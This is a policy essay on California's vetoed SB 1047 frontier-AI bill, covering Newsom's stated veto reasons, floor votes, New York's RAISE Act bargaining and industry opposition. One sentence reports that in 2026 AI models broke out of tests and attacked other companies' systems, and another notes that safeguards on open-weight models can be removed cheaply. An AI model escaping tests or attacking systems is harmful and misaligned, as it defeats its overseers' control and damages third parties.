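Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could seek the main civil penalties only if critical harm had already happened or was imminent. The text listed injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) separately, without that condition. The original bill had required harm or an imminent threat for injunctions but not for civil penalties. Brookings wrote that the change significantly weakened the bill, but it described the new condition as applying to any suit by the attorney general, including those for injunctions.

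In a second letter, sent to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) described the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm as "still a vector for overreach". Yet on penalties, the final bill was in one respect more lenient than the company's own proposal. Anthropic had been willing to let the government act against developers that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that made false statements about it, even before any harm occurred. The final bill allowed civil penalties for these violations only if they caused harm or an imminent threat.

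In its August letter, Anthropic called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It now thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it was not certain, and that companies like itself could manage the burden. This makes it harder to argue that Newsom had to choose between a veto and crippling the industry. But this was only one company's opinion, and Anthropic already had a safety framework, so it would have had less to change than a developer without one.

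### Did developers face prison for honest mistakes?

Brookings reported that Y Combinator, which invests in startups, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. This was false of the version that reached Newsom, which contained no new criminal penalties.

The claim was also wrong about the earlier versions, although they contained the perjury clause that prompted it. In his reply to Y Combinator, Wiener wrote that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." As Brookings explained, a person commits perjury in California only by willfully stating that something is true while knowing it to be false. A developer that tested a model carefully, certified it as safe and turned out to be wrong would not meet that definition.

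The March version gave honest developers more protection. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, states that a developer that made a good-faith error in its safety determination would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

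The fear had some basis, however, because executives would have had to certify, under threat of prosecution, a prediction about a model they had not yet trained. Brookings mentioned a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause, even though perjury convictions are rare. The sponsors lost little by removing the clause, which somewhat supports the bill-quality reading.

### Did the bill ban open-weight models?

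An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. People debating SB 1047 usually called these models "open-source". The developer cannot recall or switch off copies that others have downloaded. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University, argued that the shutdown requirement would therefore destroy open-source AI.

Under the final text, a developer would have had to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled, not downloaded copies. The June version was less clear because it limited the requirement to modified and unmodified copies "controlled by a developer" but also listed "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings thought this could explain some of the confusion. The August amendments applied the limit to covered models too.

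The ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was a more serious obstacle. Developers had to consider what people might do to a model after its release, and people can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Brookings cited evidence that removing them from the leading open models of 2024 took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. If a model could provide substantial help with a biological weapon, and its safeguards were this easy to remove, its developer would struggle to show that publishing the weights was reasonable. The same company might be able to offer the model safely through its own website, where it could monitor users and block dangerous requests.

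The bill could have stopped developers from openly releasing the most dangerous models, but it did not ban open-weight models. It did not affect models below the thresholds, and developers could still have openly released large models without dangerous capabilities. Its effect on open releases would have depended on how soon models over the thresholds became dangerous and how strictly courts interpreted "unreasonable". Brookings added that existing negligence law might already discourage the same releases.

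The bill made developers responsible for "derivatives" of their models as well as the originals, but its definition of a fine-tuned derivative refers to copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, that leaves out the cheap modifications that were people's main worry about open-weight models. A court might have read the clause differently, or relied on the duty to consider modifications when testing the original model. Either way, the sponsors would probably have needed to fix the definition.

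### Who would have decided that a risk was unreasonable?

The final bill belongs mainly in the second degree of restraint, a legal duty to prevent harm, with disclosure requirements attached. The Assembly committee stressed in its June analysis that the bill was neither a licensing system nor a ban on models above a certain size. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Codifying them still matters, because a company can drop its own policy whenever it likes. By contrast, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards".

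Under SB 1047, the developer would test the model, judge the remaining risk and decide whether to release it, without needing anyone's permission. An auditor might later disagree, but as Anthropic pointed out, the developer would not have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general could then sue, and a court would decide whether the developer had broken the law.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed that protocol, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its precautions compared with those of similar developers. The comparison would put pressure on a company that was more careless than its competitors, but if the whole industry was careless, each company would look fairly normal. The bill therefore made these factors relevant "but not conclusive".

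An injunction could have brought the bill close to the third degree, a public power to block or withdraw a model. If the attorney general persuaded a judge that a release would be illegal, the judge could forbid it. The final bill no longer listed shutting down or deleting a model as remedies, but it still allowed any relief the court thought appropriate. Calvin described the standard for an injunction as "high but reachable", because California law requires a threat of irreparable injury. Officials could not have ordered a company to stop on their own authority, which some 2026 proposals would allow.

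The attorney general would also have needed to learn of the danger in time. The company would have had to send its protocol, including its plans for testing the model, before training began. But its first statement on the model's actual dangers would not have been due until 30 days after it started using or releasing the model. Unless an employee raised the alarm or the company had to report a safety incident, that statement might have been the attorney general's first warning. If the model was open-weight, a court order at that point could not have recalled copies people had already downloaded.

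## Newsom's stated reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill covered the wrong AI systems and lacked a proper basis in evidence. In explaining the veto, he did not criticize the bill's liability rules, its shutdown requirement or its effect on open-source AI, though much of the public argument concerned them. He agreed with Wiener that California should act against catastrophic risks, and he promised to work with the legislature on another approach.

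### What he said before the veto

In the months before the veto, Newsom talked more about protecting the AI industry than about gaps in the bill. At an event in San Francisco in May 2024, he warned against overregulation and, according to the news site PYMNTS, said he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries".

He discussed SB 1047 itself on September 17, on stage at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said of AI, as Bloomberg reported in *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He added that some of the other AI bills on his desk were "more surgical." According to the fullest account of the talk, TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he worried about a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, and separated demonstrable risks from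 hypothetical ones, saying "I can't solve for everything." But he also hinted that people had exaggerated how much the bill would immediately disrupt the industry. He was more concerned about what several years of badly chosen laws would do to California's lead.

At that point Newsom said he was still undecided. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he described watching two AI experts argue backstage about whether he should sign. With a bill like this one, he said, "it depends on who the last person on the call was". A governor with firm objections to the bill's design would have had little reason to talk this way, though Newsom may have been joking or avoiding a commitment.

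### Size and cost as the trigger

Newsom wrote in his veto message that a key question was whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation used to develop a model, as in SB 1047, or on the system's "actual risks".

The best argument for Newsom's position is that computation is a rough measure of danger and becomes rougher over time. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $150 million, and within a year better methods halve the computation needed for the same abilities (the rate is invented). A second company could then build an equally dangerous model with 10^26 operations for about $75 million, which SB 1047 would not have covered. Officials could not have lowered the bill's cost threshold, so closing this gap would have taken a new law.

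Supporters of the bill can reasonably answer that size only decided which developers it covered. Whether those developers could release a model depended on its remaining risk, which is close to what Newsom wanted. Some of the duties began before training, when nobody can measure a model's actual risks. A size threshold also spares small companies. Kelsey Piper, whose reaction Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, mentioned low barriers to entry for startups as a reason to treat the most expensive models differently.

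This objection does not fit well with Newsom's signing of SB 53 a year later, since that law uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. He could reply that a crude threshold does less harm when the law requires less of developers. But the threshold alone was clearly not enough to make him veto a bill.

### Smaller models and a false sense of security

Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". The concern is reasonable because a model trained only on biological data, for example, might need far less computation than a general chatbot and still help someone design a dangerous virus. If voters and legislators believed they had already dealt with catastrophic AI risk, they might overlook the risk from such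 models.

The obvious reply is that a bill with too narrow a scope should be widened, because vetoing it leaves every model uncovered. Michael Cohen, another critic whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough. He could also have started with rules for large models and extended them later. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill went through the legislature. Newsom does sometimes ask for changes. In his veto of a driverless truck bill that same weekend, he wrote that he had offered several amendments without success, the Los Angeles Times reported.

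The objection is also in tension with what Newsom had said at Dreamforce. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that according to the veto message "the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can burden some companies too heavily and miss dangers elsewhere. But they call for opposite remedies, because covering smaller models would have made any chilling effect worse. Like Piper, Mowshowitz did not believe that a broader bill would have had a better chance.

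SB 53 supports their doubts. It requires only large developers to publish a safety framework, so if a narrow law creates a false sense of security, SB 53 should create one too. It does address a related concern in the veto message, that rules must adapt to a fast-moving technology. The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to it every year, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

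### High-risk uses

Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and that it would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". This objection assumes that danger depends on how people use AI. A small program that helps run an electrical grid could cause more damage than a huge model that answers customers' questions, so on this view it makes sense to regulate the first and not the second.

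Newsom's remark about basic functions is misleading, however, because the bill would have placed no new obligations on a shop that merely used a large model to answer its customers.

Rules about uses work best when the user is a hospital, an employer or another organization that officials can find and inspect. A person who wants to make a biological weapon will ignore the rules. Mowshowitz argued that once a capable general model is available, people can quickly turn it to almost any purpose, so only the developer can prevent a catastrophe. Dean Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, disliked regulating uses too. He noted that would-be government contractors in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that policymakers were drifting toward similar paperwork for everyone.

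Newsom's record fits this reason better, because he has often regulated particular uses of AI. In the month before the veto, he signed a bill that prevents health insurers from letting AI replace a clinician's decision about care, as listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). In September 2026, he signed laws that forbid employers to rely only on AI when disciplining or dismissing someone, and that protect doctors' freedom to use their own judgment, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

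But Newsom has also signed bills that regulate AI regardless of how it is used. Another of the bills he signed in 2024 requires AI developers to publish information about their training data, and SB 53 applies to frontier models.

### The demand for evidence and the expert report

Newsom wrote that the public should not have to settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". In other words, he wanted the rules to come after evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving. He had drawn the same distinction between demonstrable and hypothetical risks at Dreamforce.

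The science of AI safety was immature in 2024, as Anthropic had also warned that July. Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and that it was "patently absurd" to suggest it lacked an empirical basis. This only partly answers Newsom, because experts can agree that a danger is real without knowing how to prevent it. A better reply is that the bill's testing and record-keeping requirements would have produced much of the missing evidence.

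On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three people to lead a group that would gather this evidence:

- Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had argued that SB 1047 would destroy open-source AI.
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and a former justice of the California Supreme Court.
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley.

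The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released its final report on June 17. Its outside reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had supported SB 1047. The report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, takes no position on any particular bill. It recommends an approach that it calls "trust but verify", with these main elements:

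- Developers should publish more about their data, their safety practices and the tests they run before release.
- Outside researchers should be able to evaluate models without legal risk, and the law should protect employees who report dangers.
- Developers should have to report harmful incidents to the government, while users could do so voluntarily.
- The threshold for each rule should match the rule's purpose, and officials should be able to change both the number and the thing it measures.

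The report partly supported Newsom on compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that lawmakers should not rely on training computation alone, because it is a poor guide to how people will use a model and because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less of it. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organization can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also noted that developers were improving their models by using more computation when the models run, which a training threshold does not count. However, they thought a compute threshold could work as an easy first filter to identify developers who need closer scrutiny, much as SB 1047 had used it.

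The report gave less support to Newsom's position on evidence. It argued that governments can act on predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as well as on harm that has already happened. For example, people don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. The report also found that the evidence of serious danger had grown since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out the need for them. Both warnings came from large developers of the kind SB 1047 was meant to cover, not from makers of small, specialized models.

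Newsom's demand for evidence is the stated reason that best fits his later conduct. He had his report within nine months and signed SB 53 three months after that, so he did not use the call for more research to postpone a decision indefinitely, as politicians can. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, called the report a "roadmap" and said that SB 53 built on it. But the report did not conclude that a legal duty to prevent harm would be a mistake, and he could have cited most of the same evidence in support of a stronger law.

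### The cost to innovation

Newsom's remarks in September had been mostly about the industry's health, but he wrote little about it in the veto message. He said the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", and near the end he mentioned the danger of needlessly thwarting AI's promise.

A more concrete argument for the veto than the one Newsom made is that California would lose tax revenue and some of its influence over AI developers if they moved away. By his count, the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, an industry group that opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for the state's social safety net.

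Supporters answered that any developer the bill covered was large enough to afford some testing and paperwork, and Anthropic had told Newsom in August that it expected to manage the burden. Newsom also hinted that people were exaggerating the immediate effects, which weakens the argument further.

Newsom's other decisions suggest that he weighs the industry's interests heavily but does not always put them first. In 2024 he signed a bill restricting addictive social media feeds for children, which two technology trade groups opposed. In September 2026, after AI models had broken out of tests and attacked other companies' systems, he asked for recommendations on a "kill switch" for frontier models. Kuang called this a "change of tune". Newsom seems to have become willing to give up more to limit AI as the danger became more visible.

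### What he conceded

Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. He said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve or thought California had no role in dealing with national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

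Newsom wrote in his veto message that safety protocols are essential. As Mowshowitz observed, this is odd, because the bill's main effect would have been to require such protocols.

These concessions are still better evidence of Newsom's views than his criticisms are, because he had easier options. He could have dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation or said, as California congresswoman Zoe Lofgren did in a statement KQED quoted, that the federal government should handle the issue. Either position would have given him grounds to reject every later bill. Instead he made a public statement that Wiener could hold him to, and Wiener immediately said he was glad the governor agreed.

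Newsom has continued to argue that California should act on its own if necessary. He used the release of the expert report in June 2025 to attack the proposed federal moratorium on US state AI laws (Governor of California, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, 2025). Opposing President Trump was also politically useful for a Democrat with national ambitions, so this is only modest evidence that Newsom believes in the position.

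### Why the message cannot settle the matter

Governors address veto messages to legislators, but know that companies, donors, journalists and voters will read them too. A bill's sponsors can learn from the message what might succeed next time. Governors also use these messages to protect their reputations, so they tend to give the reasons that sound best.

TechCrunch suggested that Newsom might have been playing to the crowd when he spoke at Dreamforce, where many people disliked the bill. He emphasized California's dominance in AI there, while in the veto message, which the wider public would read, he emphasized dangers the bill didn't cover. He demanded evidence in both places, which makes that reason a little more credible.

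Few commentators thought the veto message gave Newsom's real reasons. Mowshowitz found only one person, Ball, who thought even part of it was sincere. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gave KQED a charitable explanation, in which officials without the expertise to predict the bill's effects may have heard so many warnings from the industry that a veto seemed safer. If so, Newsom's doubts could have been real even if the reasons in the message were not why he vetoed the bill.

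The veto message is weak evidence for the bill-quality reading. Taken literally, it fits that reading best, because Newsom accepts the goal, criticizes the design and promises to try again. But he might have written much the same message if either of the other readings were true. A governor who would not accept the downsides of limiting AI would still prefer to present the veto as a disagreement about thresholds, and one who had given in to donors would be unlikely to admit it.

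SB 53 offers a partial check on these reasons, because Newsom signed it although it kept several of the features he had criticized in SB 1047. By then he had his expert report, and the new bill left out the legal duty to prevent harm. If he signed because of the report, he was broadly honest in the veto message, which supports the view that he vetoed SB 1047 because of the bill's quality. If he signed because the duty was gone, he left his most important reason out of the message, and he may simply have been unwilling to impose that duty, or under too much pressure not to. His signature doesn't show which change mattered, because both had happened by the time he signed.

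## Votes in state legislatures and the power of a single governor

Newsom's veto stopped a bill that majorities in both houses of the California legislature had supported. The following June, New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill by wider margins, and Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on rewriting it. These votes are the main evidence for the blockage reading. The table compares each floor vote with the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

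| Floor vote | Yes | No | Not voting, absent or vacant | Override needs | Yes votes above or below that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate, May 21, 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 27 of 40 | 5 above |
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 28, 2024 | 48 | 16 | 16 | 54 of 80 | 6 below |
| SB 1047, California Senate, August 29, 2024 | 30 | 9 | 1 | 27 of 40 | 3 above |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 58 | 1 | 4 | 42 of 63 | 16 above |
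| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 119 | 22 | 9 | 100 of 150 | 19 above |

### The votes on SB 1047

The California Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1, according to the official history in CalMatters' *SB 1047*. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the other seven senators did not vote. Two of the 32 Democrats then in the Senate, Ben Allen and Marie Alvarado-Gil, are not on the list of yes votes, so at least two Republicans must have voted for the bill.

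The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) names the members on each side. Forty-six Democrats and two Republicans voted yes, while nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no. The two Republican supporters, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, were both leaving the Assembly that year.

Other totals for this vote still circulate. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41 to 9, and Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. Assembly members can add or change their votes later the same day if the result stays the same, so early counts are often out of date. A bill needs exactly 41 yes votes, which suggests that seven members added theirs after the bill had enough votes to pass. The vote was not necessarily close, though, because the presiding officer can close the roll as soon as a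 bill has enough support.

The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Eight Republicans voted no, as did Josh Becker, a Silicon Valley Democrat who had voted yes in May. The Senate had only one other Republican, so at least 29 of the 30 supporters were Democrats. Marc Berman, a Democrat whose Assembly district overlaps Becker's, supported the bill, so living near the industry did not determine how a legislator voted.

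Opposition grew as the bill came closer to becoming law. Three Senate committees approved it in April and May without a no vote. The three Assembly committees that followed approved it by 8 to 0, 9 to 1 and 11 to 3. Yet the sponsors were weakening the bill during this period, most of all in the August amendments, which Tech Policy Press describes as following "industry engagement". Legislators were probably responding to the higher stakes of the vote rather than to the concessions. A yes vote in May carried little political risk, because everyone knew that the Assembly would rework the bill, and few people outside the industry had heard of it. By August the bill was famous, and a yes vote might make it law.

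### Was an override ever realistic?

The legislature could in theory have overridden the veto. The Senate had more than enough votes, and the Assembly was six short of the 54 it needed. Nine Assembly Democrats had not voted, two of them because they were ill. Votes from six of those nine would have been enough if every Assembly member who supported the bill had also voted to override.

There was almost no chance that the legislature would override the veto. It last overrode a governor in 1979, when Jerry Brown was in office. Democrats have held two-thirds of the seats in both houses for much of the past decade but have never used them to override a veto, even when a governor of their own party vetoed bills that had passed unanimously. Legislators need the governor to sign their other bills, and in 2024 Newsom still had more than two years left in office.

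The timing made an override harder still. The legislature had finished its regular work on August 31, four weeks before the veto. The state constitution allows votes on vetoed bills after that date, but members would have had to return to Sacramento during an election campaign, before the session expired at the end of November. Senate staff prepared the usual analysis for reconsidering the veto, which listed 27 as the number of votes required. The bill's official history, as reproduced by CalMatters, ends with that reconsideration still pending.

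California's legislature has not overridden a veto in more than 40 years. It would have let the veto of SB 1047 stand whether legislators badly wanted the bill or hardly cared about it, so the lack of an override is very weak evidence of how much they supported it.

### How Hochul bargained over the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, were Democrats. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted yes. Most California Republicans had declined to support SB 1047 ten months earlier. This contrast suggests that regulating frontier AI had not become a fixed party issue.

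Both New York votes were well above two-thirds, yet the governor still got most of what she wanted. Her influence came from the months between a bill's passage and her decision on it, and the bargaining usually goes like this:

1. The legislature passes a bill, often in June, but does not formally send it to the governor straight away. Until it does, she has no deadline.
2. The governor's lawyers tell the sponsors which parts she objects to and propose new wording.
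3. The legislature sends her the bill, often in December. Once lawmakers have gone home for the year she has 30 days to act, and a bill she does not sign in that time dies.
4. If the two sides agree, she signs the bill and the legislature passes the chapter amendment early in the new year. If they do not agree, she can veto the bill.

The sponsors bargain from a weak position, and most would rather have a weaker law than a veto. By December their colleagues have left Albany, the state capital, and legislative leaders would have to call everyone back to fight over a single bill. If the sponsors start again in January, they have to pass the bill through both houses a second time and send it to the same governor.

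Hochul used this process on the RAISE Act. In December 2025 she proposed replacing most of the text with language from California's SB 53. Bores and Gounardes won back some stricter terms, including a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents. But they gave up the bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it became mainly a transparency law.

Newsom's veto and Hochul's bargaining led to similar laws. In both US states the legislature approved a legal duty to prevent harm, the governor refused it, and the legislature then accepted a weaker bill. Tsebelis's theory predicts this when the governor is the least willing veto player. The two cases differed mostly in procedure and speed. New York's custom allowed Hochul to get a weaker law out of the same bill, while Californians waited a year for a new bill.

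### Virginia's veto of HB 2094

Both of those governors are Democrats. On March 24, 2025, Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed House Bill 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, sponsored by the Democratic delegate Michelle Maldonado. The bill dealt with a different problem from SB 1047, though people sometimes list the two together as defeated AI safety bills.

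HB 2094 covered AI systems that play a major part in important decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required the companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care against discrimination. It had no compute threshold and did not try to prevent mass casualties. It could have applied to a small program that ranked job applicants, but not to a frontier model that nobody used for such decisions.

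Youngkin argued that the bill would burden businesses, discourage investment and eliminate jobs, and that existing laws protected people against discrimination and misuse of their data. A Virginia governor can send a bill back with proposed amendments, which the legislature can accept by a simple majority. Youngkin vetoed the bill instead, which suggests that he objected to its whole approach.

Virginia's HB 2094 had much narrower support than the bills in California and New York. The Virginia Senate passed it by 21 to 19, matching the split of seats between Democrats and Republicans, and Democrats held only 51 of the 100 seats in the House of Delegates. An override needs two-thirds of the members present in each house, so many Republicans would have had to vote against their own governor. The veto was an ordinary disagreement between two parties sharing power, so it is weak evidence of what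 happens when a single official resists a broad majority.

Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether an AI system makes critical decisions. Virginia's HB 2094 regulated such decisions, and Governor Youngkin vetoed it. This does not show that Newsom was insincere, since he and Youngkin have different politics. But it is a reason to doubt that governors would readily accept AI bills just because they regulated uses instead of models.

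### How much a yes vote shows

Expectations of a veto probably explain little of the support for SB 1047, though some legislators may have voted yes only because they expected one. Newsom had not said what he would do, and when the bill reached him the Los Angeles Times called his decision unclear. If a yes vote had carried no political risk, it would also be hard to explain why seven Assembly Democrats voted no and seven others who were not ill did not vote.

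The problem is more serious in New York, where legislators know that the governor can renegotiate a bill after they pass it. Many of them may have treated the RAISE Act as an opening offer, and the 58 senators who voted for it did not have to decide whether they wanted it to take effect as written. The 58 to 1 vote shows that hardly any senators minded supporting AI regulation in public, but it is weaker evidence of support for the act itself than the margin suggests.

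Abstentions in California make the opposition look smaller than it was. Thirteen Assembly members who answered the morning roll call on August 28 have no recorded vote on SB 1047. All 13 voted for the bills immediately before and after it, which each passed 77 to 0, so they were almost certainly avoiding the vote on SB 1047. The California State Assembly noted that three members changed a recorded yes to "not voting" on a water bill the same day, so members plainly treat abstaining as a position of its own. Abstaining gives a member's opponents less to use in a campaign than a no vote does.

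The two Senate votes suggest that some legislators who do not vote on a bill oppose it. In May one senator voted no and seven did not vote, while in August nine voted no and one did not vote. If the 13 Assembly members who did not vote on SB 1047 had all opposed it, the Assembly would have been divided 48 to 29, still a comfortable majority but too small to override a veto.

Wide majorities can also reflect concessions that sponsors have already made. Concessions cannot explain the Senate's 32 to 1 vote, the bill's best result, because that version still included a new regulator, the perjury clause and civil penalties that applied even if no harm had occurred. They may well explain the Assembly result. The full Assembly voted only on the weakened bill, so nobody knows whether the stronger one would have won the 41 votes it needed to pass.

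Legislative leaders had an easier way to stop SB 1047, in committee. The Appropriations committees in both houses placed it on their "suspense file", a list of bills that cost public money. These committees decide on hundreds of such bills at once, and many die there without a floor vote. AB 331, an earlier California bill against discrimination by automated decision tools, died in an Appropriations committee, but SB 1047 passed both. Leaders who let a controversial bill through may only be leaving the decision to the governor, but they could have stopped this one before it reached him.

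### What the votes do for the blockage reading

The votes support the central claim of the blockage reading, that most legislators in California and New York were willing to impose a legal duty on frontier developers. Sixty percent of all Assembly members and 75% of all senators in California backed SB 1047 in its final form, when it was well known and might have become law. These votes are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the unwillingness reading, that elected officials in general refuse to burden AI companies.

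Hochul also refused a legal duty to prevent harm, although her legislature and donors were different from Newsom's. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the obstacle may come with the job, so the votes do not support Scott Alexander's more optimistic point that "one specific governor" was in the way. A governor is responsible for a state's whole economy and is the obvious person to blame if companies leave, while one legislator among 120 or 213 can vote for safety and share the responsibility. If the obstacle does come with the job, replacing Newsom may matter less than supporters of SB 1047 hope. Pritzker signed the Illinois law in 2026, which shows that governors differ in how much they will accept, but audits still leave the decision about releasing a model to its developer.

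None of these floor votes was on a ban or on giving government the power to block a model. A legislator could support a duty that applied to a few large companies, one of which considered it manageable, and still refuse to let an official shut off a product that millions of people use.

Legislators' actions after the veto are the best evidence so far against the view that Newsom alone blocked a restraint they wanted. They could have passed SB 1047 again in 2025 and forced him to veto it a second time. Instead, Wiener introduced a bill without the duty, and the Senate passed it unanimously. Legislators may have expected another veto, but they may also have been relieved to have an easier bill to support.

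Xavier Becerra's first year as governor of California should help show which of the two explanations is right. If he says he would sign a bill creating a legal duty to prevent harm and the legislature passes one, the blockage explanation will look much stronger. It will look much weaker if the bill dies on the suspense file, or if members who voted for SB 1047 in 2024 begin to abstain once they know the governor will sign.

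## Industry and investor opposition

Much of the AI industry fought SB 1047, and commentators such as Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely blamed the industry for the veto. But the opponents had serious arguments, which Newsom could have found convincing without giving in to pressure.

### Who took which side

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, wrote to California politicians about SB 1047. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, with a copy to Newsom. Anthropic had become less critical after the August amendments and leaned toward the bill, although Brice reported that it declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version.

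Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, had sent Wiener a longer and more legalistic letter on August 2. Google, Meta, Y Combinator and trade groups such as Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it had more reason than OpenAI to worry about being held responsible for what others did with them.

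Some of the opposition came from Newsom's own party. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House, wrote to Wiener on August 7 that she saw "a real risk that companies will decide to incorporate in other jurisdictions" or not release their models in California. On August 15, several of the state's members of Congress took what OpenAI called the "rare step" of asking Newsom to veto the bill if the Assembly passed it in its current form. Wiener's main amendments have the same date, so they were probably judging the older text. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, also opposed the bill. This opposition made a veto easier to defend, because Newsom could say that he agreed with senior Democrats and not just with companies.

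But some people in the AI industry supported the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok chatbot, said the decision was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass it. Musk was a bitter rival of OpenAI, but the bill would have applied to xAI too. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

Two former OpenAI employees responded to the company's opposition to the bill. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) argued that OpenAI had already agreed to largely the same requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. They said the main difference was that the bill would make developers show the public that they were keeping those commitments. Both had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely,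 so they were not neutral, but they knew its safety practices firsthand.

### Start-ups, liability and open models

Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly that a bill aimed at large companies would also hurt start-ups. It said that even young AI companies routinely had training costs above the $100 million threshold, citing the fact that many of them had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold in SB 1047 applied to the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and earlier models.

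The firm also warned that the bill would cover more companies over time, because the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations would reach it in about 20 months. This growth is a good reason to expect that the bill would soon have covered the leading developers, but a weaker reason to fear for start-ups, because models that cost less than $100 million to train would have stayed exempt.

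The argument about compliance costs is more persuasive. Large companies already employ many lawyers, while a start-up has to hire them from outside, so the same paperwork takes a larger share of its budget. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that cautious lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable risk, making their disclosures less useful to officials. It cited accounting research finding that, past a certain point, extra financial disclosures led analysts to make worse decisions. It also pointed out that auditors had no agreed standards for judging AI safety. These problems affect laws that only require disclosure as well as laws like SB 1047.

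The firm argued that federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks, so lawmakers should punish people who do these things and leave the technology alone. Societies treat most general-purpose tools this way, and for good reason, since a toolmaker usually cannot predict or control what a customer will do. But punishing only misuse has the same weakness for catastrophes as Newsom's preference for regulating uses, because someone who wants to kill thousands of people may ignore the law. That person also could never compensate the victims.

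Andreessen Horowitz also said that the bill would expand liability, because developers' contracts with users often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. But those terms do not protect a company whose carelessness gets people killed, which was the main kind of harm the bill addressed.

A better objection was that shutting down a model would hurt innocent customers. If a court ordered a shutdown, every business that relied on the model could suddenly lose access. The firm also feared that hackers could exploit a built-in shutdown mechanism. Any law that lets officials withdraw a model has these drawbacks, so a government that sincerely wanted to stop a dangerous system could still hesitate.

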